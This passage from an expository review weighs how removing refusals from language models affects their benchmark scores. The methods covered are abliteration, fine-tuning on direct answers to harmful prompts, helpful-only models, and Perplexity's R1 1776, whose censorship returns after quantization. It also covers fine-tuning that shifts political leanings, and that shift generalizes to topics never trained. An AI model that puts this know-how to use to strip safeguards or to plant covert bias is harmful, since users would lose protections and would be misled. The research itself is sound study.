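Young suggests that the circuits for refusal and for mathematical reasoning may overlap. The other two edits of Yi left its arithmetic intact, which is evidence against this, but Young counted remaining refusals only for the search method. The other edits may have preserved arithmetic because they removed fewer refusals. Each result also comes from a single run. The marking program required a strict answer format, so some answers counted as lost may have contained the right number in the wrong form.

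Young's 2026 study is much larger. It covers ten original models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, in pairs of older and newer releases. Young edited each model in four or five ways and tested the 42 resulting copies on five benchmarks that require a written answer. The average change across the five benchmarks ranged from a loss of 4.2 pp to a gain of 0.9 pp. Individual scores had standard errors of 0.7 to 3.9 pp, so a five-benchmark average has a standard error of roughly 1 pp. Changes of a point in either direction are therefore noise, but the loss of 4.2 pp is probably real. Scores on single benchmarks changed more, and one copy of OLMo 2 32B lost 13.2 pp on MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks.

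The edits behind these averages removed only some refusals. By an automatic judge's count, the original models refused 80% of harmful prompts and the edited copies still refused 32%. One edit of Gemma 4 31B did not reduce refusals at all. An edit that leaves a model unchanged can't reduce its capability, so the averages might understate the capability lost by removing refusals completely.

Results from public copies make that less likely. Young tested eight that other people had made from five of the same models. Four of them refused less often than the best of Young's own copies, and each had an average score within 1 percentage point of its original model's. One, made from Olmo 3.1 32B, refused only 0.7% of the harmful prompts. A model can therefore lose nearly all its refusals without a measurable loss on these five benchmarks. A typical edit may lower scores more, because people tend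 to publish the attempts that turned out well.

The largest loss in the study came from an attempt to make the edit more complete. In Gemma and OLMo models, each component's output is rescaled before it joins the activation, so removing r from the output before that step doesn't fully remove it from the activation. In the two-entry example, (1.44, −1.08) contains nothing along r. If the rescaling doubles the second entry, the result is (1.44, −2.16), and r·x is −0.86 instead of zero. Young modified one method to account for the rescaling and applied the corrected version to four models.

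The correction lowered refusals further in all four, at very different costs. On Gemma 2 27B and Olmo 3.1 32B no benchmark moved by more than 8 pp. OLMo 2 32B lost 8.1 pp on average, and Gemma 4 31B lost 21.4 pp, distributed as follows:

| Benchmark | Task | Change in Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Write a Python function to a description | −53.0 pp |
| MBPP | Write a short Python program | −33.6 pp |
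| IFEval | Follow checkable instructions, such as a word limit | −10.4 pp |
| MMLU-Pro | Reason in writing, then choose an option | −9.7 pp |
| GSM8K | Solve an arithmetic word problem | about −0.3 pp |

The GSM8K figure can be calculated from the average and the other four scores. This copy of Gemma kept its arithmetic ability but lost most of its programming ability, whereas Yi lost its arithmetic ability and kept its knowledge.

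MMLU-Pro covers harder material than either programming test, but its score fell much less, so difficulty alone doesn't explain where the damage appears. Programming may be fragile because one wrong character can break a program, whereas a model can recover from a clumsy sentence in a word problem. The scores also don't show whether the programs were faulty or were sound but in a form that the marking program could not run. No single benchmark would have revealed both failures. The worst copy in Young's later study would have passed GSM8K, which the earlier study identified as the most sensitive test.

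### Whether divergence predicts the loss

Young selected all 42 copies under the same limit, a first-token KL divergence of at most 0.1. The 2025 study rated values below 0.1 as excellent. The losses of 21.4 and 8.1 pp still occurred within this limit. Across 56 edited models, including these 42, first-token divergence had essentially no correlation with the change in capability (−0.03).

The limit on divergence may partly explain the weak correlation, since a correlation is harder to detect when all the values are small. The result therefore doesn't show that a divergence of 1.0 would be harmless. The 2025 figures cover a somewhat wider range, but divergence doesn't seem to predict capability loss any better there. With the search method, DeepSeek 7B had the lowest divergence of eight models, 0.043, but lost 4.5 pp on GSM8K. Mistral 7B had a divergence of 0.317 and lost almost nothing, while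 Yi had a divergence of 0.248 and lost 18.8 pp.

A measure covering the whole response did better. Young took the original models' answers to 350 harmless prompts and calculated how much less probable each edited copy made them, averaged per token. This differs slightly from whole-response KL divergence because it uses only the tokens the original model produced. The values ranged from 0.004 to 0.279 for the 42 copies. Across the 56 models, they correlated at −0.48 with the change in capability (95% interval −0.66 to −0.24), so copies that moved further from the original generally lost more.

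A correlation of that size accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the models' ranking. The four public copies that refused least had divergences between 0.085 and 0.151, compared with 0.042 to 0.060 for the best of Young's own copies. Their scores still stayed within 1 percentage point of the original model's. Whole-response divergence is useful for spotting suspicious copies, but it can't replace running the benchmarks.

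### Reasoning models

Young switched off the reasoning mode in the models that have one, so none of these results covers long chains of thought. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four models that reason before they answer: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and two small models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

In reasoning models, the chain of thought can determine whether the model refuses. Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled several chains of thought for each request, then several answers for each chain. Answers that followed the same chain varied much less between refusal and compliance than answers across different chains. In one of the DeepSeek models, the first sentence of the chain often determined the outcome, even when the alternative first sentences meant nearly the same thing. The researchers therefore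 calculated a refusal direction from the reasoning text, by comparing chains that led to refusal with those that led to compliance.

They removed this direction and ran the models on AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and a small version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Ten of the twelve scores fell, typically by 5 to 30% of their original value, or 2.5 to 15 percentage points for a model that began at 50%. AIME has so few problems that no single result on it is strong evidence, but the agreement between the results is more persuasive. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, at least ten of twelve scores would fall only about 2% of the time. The true figure is higher because each model took all three tests, so the results aren't fully independent.

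These losses are larger than any that Arditi and colleagues reported for ordinary chat models. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in reasoning models. But the main comparison by Arditi and colleagues used none of these three benchmarks, so some of the difference may come from the tests rather than the models.

Longer answers alone could explain much of why an edit hurts AIME scores more than GSM8K scores. If an edit causes an average of one answer-ruining error per 50,000 tokens, it would spoil 0.4% of 200-token answers, a plausible length for GSM8K, and 18% of 10,000-token answers. Real models correct some of their mistakes, so the failure rate would grow more slowly with length. Still, damage too small to detect on GSM8K could be obvious on AIME, even if reasoning and refusal have nothing in common.

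The edit also caused more chains to hit the token limit before finishing. On harmful prompts, the share rose from 0.3–2.4% to 2.4–4.1%, depending on the model. If the benchmarks had similar rates, unfinished chains would explain only a small part of the losses. When the researchers instead used a second direction, calculated from the end of the prompt, about 40% of GPT-OSS-20B's chains never finished, and some of them looped or turned into gibberish. The benchmark scores come from edits with the first direction, so they don't include this failure.

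### Shared machinery or a crude edit

Of two edits to Gemma 4 31B, the one that removed more refusals did far less damage. Young's corrected variant still refused about 20% of harmful prompts, and the edit lowered scores by 21.4 pp on average. The other edit, fitted to the weights by numerical optimization without using a refusal direction, left refusals on 0.6% and lowered scores by no more than 4.2 pp. This is a rough test of whether refusing and reasoning depend on the same parts of a model. If they did, the loss should grow with the number of refusals removed, whatever the method. It didn't, so most of the 21.4 pp must come from the way Young's edit worked.

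The other corrected copies show the same pattern. The correction lowered OLMo 2 32B's refusal rate by a further 3.1 pp, the smallest reduction of the four, yet that copy had the second-largest loss. It lowered Olmo 3.1 32B's refusal rate by a further 7.5 pp, and no benchmark score changed by more than 8 pp. Young also cites research that traced safety behaviour to about 3% of a model's parameters and found them largely separate from those that support general usefulness.

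Each of these results comes from a single edited copy of a model. When Young repeated ten of the edits with a different random seed, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 pp and by as much as 25.2 pp. Capability may also vary between runs, so one bad copy isn't enough to show that a method is bad. Yi's 18.81 pp figure, for example, might have been smaller in a second run.

The evidence that refusal shares mechanisms with other abilities is strongest when the tested ability is itself close to refusal. TruthfulQA scores fall when models stop refusing. Four of the six models that Nguyen and colleagues edited also became more willing to claim as their own harmful answers that someone else had started. These results suggest that refusal belongs to a wider group of cautious behaviours, which may be impossible to remove one at a time by editing the weights. Neither result implies that the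 model knows less.

For reasoning models, it is still unclear whether the losses are specific to refusal. The direction came from text in which the model was reasoning while deciding whether to refuse, so it may well contain something the model needs for reasoning in general. It may also be a poor estimate. The researchers chose where in the network to take it from based on how well removing it suppressed refusals and whether the model still produced complete, coherent answers, not on whether benchmark scores held up. It also had little similarity to the direction from the end of the prompt, which suggests that neither fully captures refusal. Removing random directions from the same four models and rerunning AIME and GPQA would help answer the question.

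## Removing refusals by further training

Training removes refusals with examples, whereas abliteration calculates a change to the model. A developer with a base model can leave refusals out of the example answers, so that the assistant never learns to give them. Anyone with a finished open-weight assistant can train it further on direct answers to questions it used to refuse. Only the second method leaves an original assistant to compare with the new one. An assistant made the first way usually differs from other assistants in its whole post-training, so a difference in their scores could have many causes.

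### How an example answer replaces a refusal

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make each example answer more probable, token by token. For an answer of T tokens, it reduces this quantity:

loss = −(1 / T) × Σₜ log p(token t, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

Suppose a model almost always refuses a question, so it gives the first word of a direct answer a probability of 1%. With natural logarithms, that word adds 4.6 to the sum, while a later word that already has a probability of 95% adds 0.05. Training therefore most affects the opening words, where the response becomes either a refusal or an answer, and hardly affects text the model would have written anyway.

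The side effects depend on the rest of the answer. If the examples come from another model or a website, many of their ordinary words are also improbable under the model being trained, and training on each of them changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Direct answers in an unfamiliar style should therefore cause the same side effects as Xie and colleagues' bare refusals, which did less damage once the model had rephrased them.

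### Leaving refusals out from the start

Hobbyists built many of the uncensored chat models of 2023 by training on filtered data. Public training datasets at the time often consisted of ChatGPT's answers, and the hobbyists first deleted the refusals and disclaimers.

A team at Hugging Face did something similar for its chat model Zephyr. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, started from the base model Mistral 7B and 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5. Their first version capitalized words incorrectly and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalization and filtered out the unwanted responses, which left about 200,000 dialogues. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B Alpha*, written for an early release, reports that removing the alignment built into the datasets raised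 the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful. It also warns that the model is likely to produce problematic text.

This would be a negative alignment tax, but the evidence is weak. The filtering removed more than 85% of the dialogues, and the team also repaired the capitalization, so refusals and disclaimers were only part of what changed. In addition, GPT-4 grades the MT-Bench replies from 1 to 10 and will probably give lower scores to replies with pointless disclaimers about personal experience, so the score could rise without any gain in knowledge or reasoning.

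Hermes 4, which Nous Research released in August 2025, raises the same difficulty on a much larger scale. In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe training Llama 3.1 at 70 and 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 at 14 billion on about 5 million examples, 3.5 million of which include written-out reasoning. To measure refusals, they wrote RefusalBench, a set of 166 prompts from 32 categories that leading models tend to refuse. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories, such as suicide and self-harm, where refusing earns the point. Hermes 4 405B scored 57.1 in reasoning mode, compared with 21.7 for Meta's own Llama 3.1 405B and 11.3 for GPT-5.

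Teknium and colleagues also published scores for models of similar size from other companies. In reasoning mode the smaller models compare as follows:

| Test | Hermes 4 14B | Qwen3 14B | Hermes 4 70B | Cogito 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench (higher = fewer refusals) | 74.3 | 42.2 | 59.5 | 15.3 |
| MMLU | 84.1 | 84.7 | 88.4 | 91.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.2 | 62.0 | 66.1 | 59.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 55.4 | 77.5 | 73.5 | 32.2 |
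| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.5 | 61.2 | 50.5 | 32.1 |

Hermes 4 14B and Qwen3 14B share a base model, but Nous Research and Alibaba then trained them on entirely different data, so the 22 pp loss on AIME in the 14B columns doesn't measure the effect of fewer refusals. The 41 pp gain in the 70B columns doesn't measure it either.

A fix Nous Research made to the 14B model shows how much those other differences can matter. After the main training, the model was still reasoning when it hit the 40,960-token limit on 60% of its LiveCodeBench attempts, and it scored 28.6%. The team then trained it to stop reasoning at 30,000 tokens and give an answer. This change, which was unrelated to refusals, cut unfinished attempts to 0.1% and raised the score to 42.5%. Hermes 4 does show that a model can refuse rarely and still reason well. The 405B model scored 81.9% on AIME 2024, within 5 pp of the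 updated version of DeepSeek-R1.

### R1 1776

Retraining a finished model allows a more direct comparison. The best-known case is R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1 that the AI search company Perplexity released in February 2025. Perplexity wanted to remove the model's evasions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, not its refusals in general.

Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the company's account of how it gathered the data. Human experts identified about 300 censored topics. Perplexity built a classifier to recognize these topics in several languages and used it to search its users' prompts. The company kept prompts flagged with high confidence, provided the users had agreed to their use in training and the text contained no personally identifiable information. This produced a dataset of 40,000 prompts.

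*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes the training as fine-tuning on curated pairs of questions and answers. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity counted finding accurate, well-reasoned answers among its biggest challenges, and it didn't disclose its exact sources for them or for the chains of reasoning.

To measure what remained of the censorship, Perplexity put together more than 1,000 test questions in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged whether each reply evaded the question or gave an overly sanitized answer. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page for the full model of 671 billion parameters, reports that it performed on par with DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity also released a distilled version, a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs, built on Llama 70B. Perplexity's *R1 1776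 Distill Llama 70B* compares it with DeepSeek's own distilled Llama:

| Test | DeepSeek's 70B version | R1 1776 70B version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured censorship | 80.53 | 0.2 | −80.33 |
| AIME 2024 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.5 | 94.8 | +0.3 |
| MMLU | 88.52 | 88.40 | −0.12 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 84.55 | 84.83 | +0.28 |
| GPQA | 65.2 | 65.05 | −0.15 |

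The censorship almost disappeared, and no capability score moved by more than 0.3 points. These are the company's own figures. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so for a model that gets 70% in a single attempt, the standard error is about 8 pp, and two identical scores can't rule out a sizeable loss. MMLU is large enough to reveal a loss of 1 pp at this level of accuracy, but it wouldn't reveal a loss in long reasoning.

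The two models may also have been tested under different settings. Perplexity notes that it measured the original model's MMLU and DROP scores itself because DeepSeek hadn't reported them, so the original's scores on the other three tests seem to come from DeepSeek's paper. If so, those three comparisons use runs by two different companies, and a difference in prompts or token limits could have hidden a small loss.

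### Outside tests of the full model

Microsoft tested the full R1 1776 when it released a rival, MAI-DS-R1, which is also a retrained DeepSeek-R1. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, its own model matched the original on general knowledge and reasoning and did slightly better than R1 1776. The clearest gap was on a set of grade-school word problems in Chinese, where Microsoft found a "significant regression" in R1 1776. Microsoft had an interest in finding its rival worse, but a side effect in Chinese is plausible because Perplexity's training was all about Chinese censorship.

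Microsoft trained MAI-DS-R1 from DeepSeek-R1 using about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics where the original had shown bias, together with 110,000 safety examples from the public Tülu 3 dataset. Microsoft reports that the new model responded to 99.3% of prompts on blocked topics, 2.2 times as many as the original and the same as R1 1776, and that it cut harmful content by at least half. Microsoft used more than ten times as many examples as Perplexity's 40,000 prompts but still reports no loss of reasoning ability.

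The source of the training answers may be the reason. Microsoft ran its prompts through DeepSeek-R1 to produce the reasoning and final answers, so most of the training text was already in the model's own style. Perplexity may have used text less like the model's own, but it hasn't disclosed its sources, so this explanation is a guess.

Hugging Face user sszymczyk reported a far larger loss in *This model performs worse in complex problems compared to the DeepSeek R1*, after giving DeepSeek-R1 and R1 1776 quizzes about family relationships among 8, 16, 32 or 64 people. The two models scored about the same with 8 or 16 people. With 32 people, DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.5% and R1 1776 scored 67.5%. With 64 people, they scored 78.0% and 20.5%.

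If the gap is genuine, R1 1776 kept its ability on short problems and lost much of it on long ones. But a token limit would produce the same pattern in the quiz scores, because problems about bigger families need longer reasoning. A Perplexity employee raised this objection in reply, noting that DeepSeek's service doesn't count reasoning tokens towards the limit, and suggested rerunning the quiz with a much higher limit.

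### Rounding brings the censorship back

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested the 70B version of R1 1776 at 16 bits per weight, the precision at which Perplexity released it, and at 8 bits. Their method starts the model's reasoning with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", so that the model continues with a list. The researchers then test each listed topic with requests the model generated, and count the topic as refused if at least half of the attempts fail.

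The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including Taiwan, human rights and the COVID-19 pandemic, none of which the 16-bit copy refused. When the researchers asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the 16-bit copy reasoned briefly and described them, while the 8-bit copy skipped its reasoning and apologized. DeepSeek's own 70B model also skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals that Rager and colleagues examined. The return of this pattern suggests that Perplexity's training had suppressed the old behaviour without erasing it.

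Perplexity's hosted service showed similar censorship. One of the company's engineers confirmed to the researchers that the service ran a quantized copy, while the company had evaluated an unquantized one during development. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Any family quiz run through the service before the fix would have measured the effects of quantization as well as those of retraining, which makes the results harder to interpret.

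*The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, an online discussion of the result, offers several guesses about why rounding would undo the training. The training may have taught the model a fragile way of not refusing, which small numerical errors then broke. Or it may have moved the weights by less than the gap between neighbouring 8-bit values, so they rounded back, as happened with the merged Gemma adapters.

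Simple arithmetic supports a mixture of these two. Suppose the permitted values are 0.01 apart and training raises every weight by 0.001. If the original weights are spread evenly between the permitted values, about nine in ten will round to the same value as before, and the rest will round to a value 0.01 higher. The average change is still 0.001, so rounding doesn't cancel the training exactly. But the typical error in each weight's change is 0.003, three times the change itself, so an effect that depends on many small coordinated shifts could easily be lost.

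Another suggestion in the discussion is that rounding may partly restore R1's original state, because DeepSeek trained it at 8-bit precision. This explanation fits the full model better than the Llama-based version that Rager and colleagues tested. None of the guesses is based on a measurement of how far the weights moved.

Quantization usually lowers benchmark accuracy only slightly, so Perplexity's change seems to have been less robust than the model's knowledge. A small, shallow change would also explain why the benchmark scores in the company's table hardly moved. But such a change may not survive quantization, and many people who run open models at home use quantized copies. They could download a model that its maker had tested and found uncensored, and still get the original refusals.

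### Helpful-only models

AI laboratories also train "helpful-only" versions of their own models, which never refuse. They use them for internal testing, for instance to find out how dangerous a model's answers could be without safeguards. Laboratories are in the best position to measure how refusal training affects capability, because they can repeat their usual post-training without the refusal examples and keep everything else the same.

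Outside researchers have to retrain a finished model instead. Zhao and Dong (2025), in *Jinx*, did this with ten open reasoning models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. The resulting Jinx models refused between 0 and 3% of 100 harmful prompts. Zhao and Dong compared each with its original on following checkable instructions (IFEval), on the 448 questions of GPQA's main set and on the 64 problems of LiveMathBench. The results for three of the Qwen3 models were:

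| Original model | Refusals | IFEval | GPQA | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89% → 0% | 70.9 → 70.0 | 66.9 → 62.6 | 87.1 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86% → 0% | 73.2 → 69.9 | 60.3 → 59.1 | 81.6 → 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 0% | 71.1 → 68.6 | 57.6 → 51.5 | 75.0 → 63.3 |

Qwen3-8B lost 6.1 pp on GPQA and 11.7 pp on LiveMathBench, which is too much to fit Zhao and Dong's description of the loss of general ability as minor. They averaged four attempts at each problem. If this halves the variance, as in Miller's example, two independent scores would need to differ by about 4.6 pp on GPQA and 11 pp on LiveMathBench to exceed sampling error. Both of Qwen3-8B's losses are larger than that, though the LiveMathBench loss is only slightly larger. Most of the other differences are individually within sampling error, but all nine scores fell, which would rarely happen by chance alone.

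These losses are larger than any in Perplexity's table. Part of the difference may be due to the size of the behaviour change, since Jinx removed every kind of refusal and Perplexity targeted only one family of topics. The training text may also have contributed. In Zhao and Dong's sample conversations, the Jinx models built on OpenAI's, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's originals all begin their reasoning in nearly the same words, first stating what the user wants and then breaking the task down. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's originals didn't reason in this style. All ten models seem to have learned from similar examples rather than each from its own rephrasings, though Zhao and Dong describe their method only as a relatively simple recipe.

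Jinx's version of Qwen3-8B lost 11% of its original score on GPQA and 16% on LiveMathBench. Abliteration lowered the scores of reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B, by a similar share, typically 5 to 30% in tests by Yamaguchi and colleagues. Because two very different methods did roughly equal damage, the losses can't all come from a flaw specific to abliteration. It is still unclear whether refusal and long reasoning rely on the same mechanisms or whether almost any change to the weights harms long chains of reasoning. Retraining Qwen3-8B on the same number of harmless answers in Jinx's style would help to distinguish these explanations.

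## Shifting political leanings and other stated values

Testers can usually recognize a refusal from a single reply, but they have to infer a political leaning from many replies, and the result depends partly on how they ask the questions. To find out how much a political shift reduces capability, they therefore need sound measures of both.

### How testers score a leaning

The oldest method is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 24 chat models 11 political orientation tests, including the Political Compass, ten times each. A script sent each question separately, with its permitted answers, and GPT-3.5 matched the reply to one of them. Most tests placed most models left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most as centrists. Repeating a test typically changed a model's score by about 8%.

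A score near the centre can mean that a model has moderate views on everything, that it has strong views that cancel out, or that it answers at random. Five base models scored near the centre in Rozado's tests, but they often replied incoherently. GPT-3.5's classification of their replies matched Rozado's own only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for the chat models. Rozado therefore calls the base models' apparent neutrality inconclusive, and it doesn't contradict Ceron and colleagues' finding that the base version of Olmo 3 already leaned the same way as the finished versions.

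Questionnaires also force answers from models that would otherwise decline to give them. About a third of GPT-4's replies were invalid, mostly statements that it had no political preferences, and Rozado's script then repeated the question up to ten times. The resulting score reflects the answers the model gives when pressed, which may differ from what an ordinary user sees.

A simpler forced-choice test offers only two options. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 159 questions, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and counted how often a model picked the left-leaning one. The model replies with a letter, so no second model has to interpret it.

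They also used OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans by the Pew Research Center. This test compares the probabilities that a model gives to the answers with the shares of Democrats and Republicans who chose them. The distance between model and group is the average number of steps that probability would have to move along the ordered answers to make the two match, divided by the largest possible number. Then:

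closeness to a group = 1 − average distance from the group's answers

leaning = closeness to Democrats − closeness to Republicans

Suppose a question has three ordered answers and the model always picks the first. If 70% of Democrats pick the first answer, 20% the second and 10% the third, their answers are on average 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 steps from the model's, out of a possible 2, which is a distance of 0.2. If the Republican shares are 20%, 30% and 50%, the distance is 0.65. Subtracting each distance from 1 gives 0.80 for Democrats and 0.35 for Republicans, so the leaning on this question is 0.80 − 0.35 = +0.45. Over all 1,506 questions the differences are much smaller, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored +0.047.

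Judged free text comes closest to ordinary use. The model answers open questions in prose and another language model rates the answers. In most of their tests, Graham and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate each reply from 0 (right) to 1 (left) and averaged five replies to each prompt. The effect of fine-tuning is then:

shift = fine-tuned model's average rating − original model's average rating

In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a coarser scale, with GPT-4o-mini labelling each reply −1 for left or +1 for right. A judge model may have its own political leaning. If it rates every reply slightly too far to one side, the error cancels when scores are subtracted, but errors that depend on a reply's style do not.

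The methods can give different results for the same model. Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 0.58 on judged free text, slightly left of the midpoint. On the two-option questions it picked the left-leaning answer 39% of the time, which would place it right of the midpoint. Graham and colleagues then trained it on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music. Its free-text score hardly changed, but it picked the left-leaning answer 12 percentage points less often. A model's absolute position therefore means little, and a claimed shift is more convincing when two methods show it.

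### Early partisan models

Rozado also built partisan fine-tunes of GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. He trained LeftWingGPT on 34,434 passages from magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, books by writers such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz, and left-leaning answers written by GPT-3.5. He trained RightWingGPT on 31,848 passages from *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, writers such as Thomas Sowell, and synthetic answers. A third model, DepolarizingGPT, was trained on material from a think tank that tries to combine the views of both sides. All three scored roughly where he intended on the questionnaires. Rozado wanted to show how little data and computing this takes, and he did not measure capability.

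Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, did much the same with two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They took right-leaning posts from the social network Truth Social and left-leaning posts from political forums on Reddit. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, discarded posts without clear political content and, for each remaining post, wrote an instruction that the post could answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. For a second version, they had Llama 3 70B write a polished partisan answer and an opposing one to the same instruction, then trained the small models on these pairs with direct preference optimization.

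Agiza and colleagues measured the leaning with a Political Compass method adapted from Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), who had shifted smaller models by pretraining them on political text. They also had GPT-4 rate replies to a list of five prompts, two of which are identical. Both measures moved in the intended direction. *PoliTune* reports no capability benchmark either, but its sample answers suggest that some of the training harmed capability. When asked whether controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, a copy trained on the posts replied "i strongly agree. unemployment is a sign of a bad economy." That reason supports the opposite answer. The copy trained on polished pairs wrote organized paragraphs. Agiza and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the training text, which is separate from its politics.

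### Republican versions of Mistral 7B

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) reports capability scores for a model fine-tuned to hold partisan views. The researchers staged debates between simulated Republicans and Democrats and found that the characters drifted towards the underlying model's opinions. To confirm the cause, they changed those opinions by fine-tuning Mistral 7B and ran the debates again.

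They used 100 neutrally worded questions about American politics, had the model answer each one 20 times in the role of a partisan, and trained it on the resulting 2,000 answers. Training took less than ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. It changed only an adapter, whose size depends on a number called the rank. To measure the leaning, the researchers asked a character described only as an American to rate from 0 to 10 how serious a problem racism is. These are the results for the Republican versions, each averaged over three training runs:

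| Version of Mistral 7B | Racism rating | MMLU | HellaSwag | MMLU loss per point of rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.4 | 59.0% | 83.6% | |
| Rank 16 | 5.1 | 57.6% | 81.8% | 0.42 pp |
| Rank 64 | 4.3 | 56.3% | 81.2% | 0.66 pp |
| Rank 128 | 2.5 | 54.3% | 79.7% | 0.80 pp |
| Rank 256 | 1.9 | 48.6% | 73.8% | 1.60 pp |
| Rank 8 with preference training | 0.4 | 57.0% | 81.4% | 0.25 pp |

With next-word training alone, the loss grew steadily as the rating fell. On a benchmark of MMLU's size, a gap of about 1.2 percentage points or more exceeds sampling error, so even the smallest loss is probably real. Political views and general knowledge may depend on the same mechanisms, which would explain the pattern, but a larger adapter also changes the model more in every respect, and that alone could cause both the bigger shift and the bigger loss.

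The version with preference training supports the second explanation. The researchers added a stage that trained the model to prefer the Republican answer to the Democratic one. This version's rating fell the furthest, to 0.4, yet it lost only 2.0 pp on MMLU and 2.2 pp on HellaSwag. Most of the 10.4 pp that the rank-256 version lost on MMLU must therefore come from how it was trained, not from how Republican it became.

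The cause of the remaining loss of about 2 percentage points is less clear. Taubenfeld and colleagues did not train a comparison model on 2,000 apolitical answers, so any fine-tuning with this method may cause the same loss. Mistral generated the training answers itself, which shows that training on a model's own words, the remedy that worked for Xie and colleagues, doesn't protect the model from a large enough update. The researchers also trained Democratic versions, whose ratings moved the other way or hardly changed, but their benchmark table covers only the Republican ones.

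### GPT-4.1 trained on economics, music and food

Graham and colleagues ran a much better-controlled experiment on a much stronger model. They report GSM8K scores for twenty fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that doesn't reason at length before it answers. Each was trained on only 50 to 200 examples.

The main datasets use 200 economics questions, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer in dry academic prose. On the best way to raise taxes, for example, the right-leaning answer stresses how taxes on capital distort investment, the left-leaning one recommends taxing capital gains and wealth, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against fairness. The researchers made a second set by rewriting all the answers in the tone of a typical chat assistant. A third set covers 62 practical questions about business and finance, and a fourth has 100 questions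 about music, with answers that a conservative country fan or a progressive fan of pop and hip-hop might give.

The balanced versions are the most useful part of the design. They have the same questions, number of examples and training settings as the partisan ones, so they serve as the neutral-data control that Taubenfeld and colleagues lacked. The original GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% on GSM8K. The political versions scored:

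| Training data | Right-leaning | Left-leaning | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic tone | 94.1% | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Economics, assistant tone | 94.2% | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| Business and finance | 94.7% | 94.4% | 95.1% |
| Musical taste | 95.5% | 93.6% | |

Every score is within 1 percentage point of the original model's. The same is true of eight other versions: four trained on opinions about classical and popular music, two on accurate food-safety advice, one on workplace advice with a focus on diversity, and one on advertising copy for food supplements. Across all 19 versions, nine scores rose and ten fell, for an average loss of 0.1 percentage points. The six partisan versions with a balanced counterpart scored an average of 0.3 percentage points lower than their counterparts.

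Differences this small could easily be due to chance. If Graham and colleagues used all 1,319 questions, the standard error of a 94.6% score is about 0.6 pp, and two independent scores must differ by about 1.7 pp to be distinguishable, so the experiment can't rule out a 1 pp loss in any single version. The average across versions is more informative, but all 19 comparisons use the same run of the original model. If that run scored low by chance, it would hide a small loss in every comparison.

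The twentieth version, trained on false claims about food safety, scored 78.4%, a drop of 16.2 percentage points, or more than twelve standard errors.

The training changed the models' politics a great deal, which makes the 19 unchanged scores harder to dismiss. On the two-option questions, the version trained on right-leaning academic economics picked the left-leaning answer 23% of the time, compared with 60% for the balanced version and 84% for the left-leaning one. On OpinionsQA, right-leaning economics lowered GPT-4.1's leaning from +0.047 to +0.008, left-leaning economics raised it to +0.072, and the country fan's opinions moved it to −0.058, closer to Republicans than to Democrats.

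All of this fine-tuning was done through OpenAI's ordinary service, with examples that passed its moderation. An outsider can therefore shift a closed model's politics without access to its weights, but only in a copy that runs on the developer's servers.

### Views that nobody trained

The economics datasets contain only economics, but training on them changed the models' opinions on nearly everything, which Graham and colleagues call ideological generalization. On economics questions kept out of training, the academic versions moved right or left, as intended, by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They moved by about 0.2 across ten areas that the training never mentioned, including criminal justice, medicine, the environment and cultural taste. The workplace dataset, which has only 50 examples, moved the model left by 0.15 on average.

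Prompting had a much narrower effect than fine-tuning. When the researchers put five of the right-leaning examples in the prompt instead of training on them, the original model's answers about economics leaned nearly as far right as the fine-tuned model's. On criminal justice, the prompted model moved slightly to the left, while the fine-tuned model moved to the right by about 0.3.

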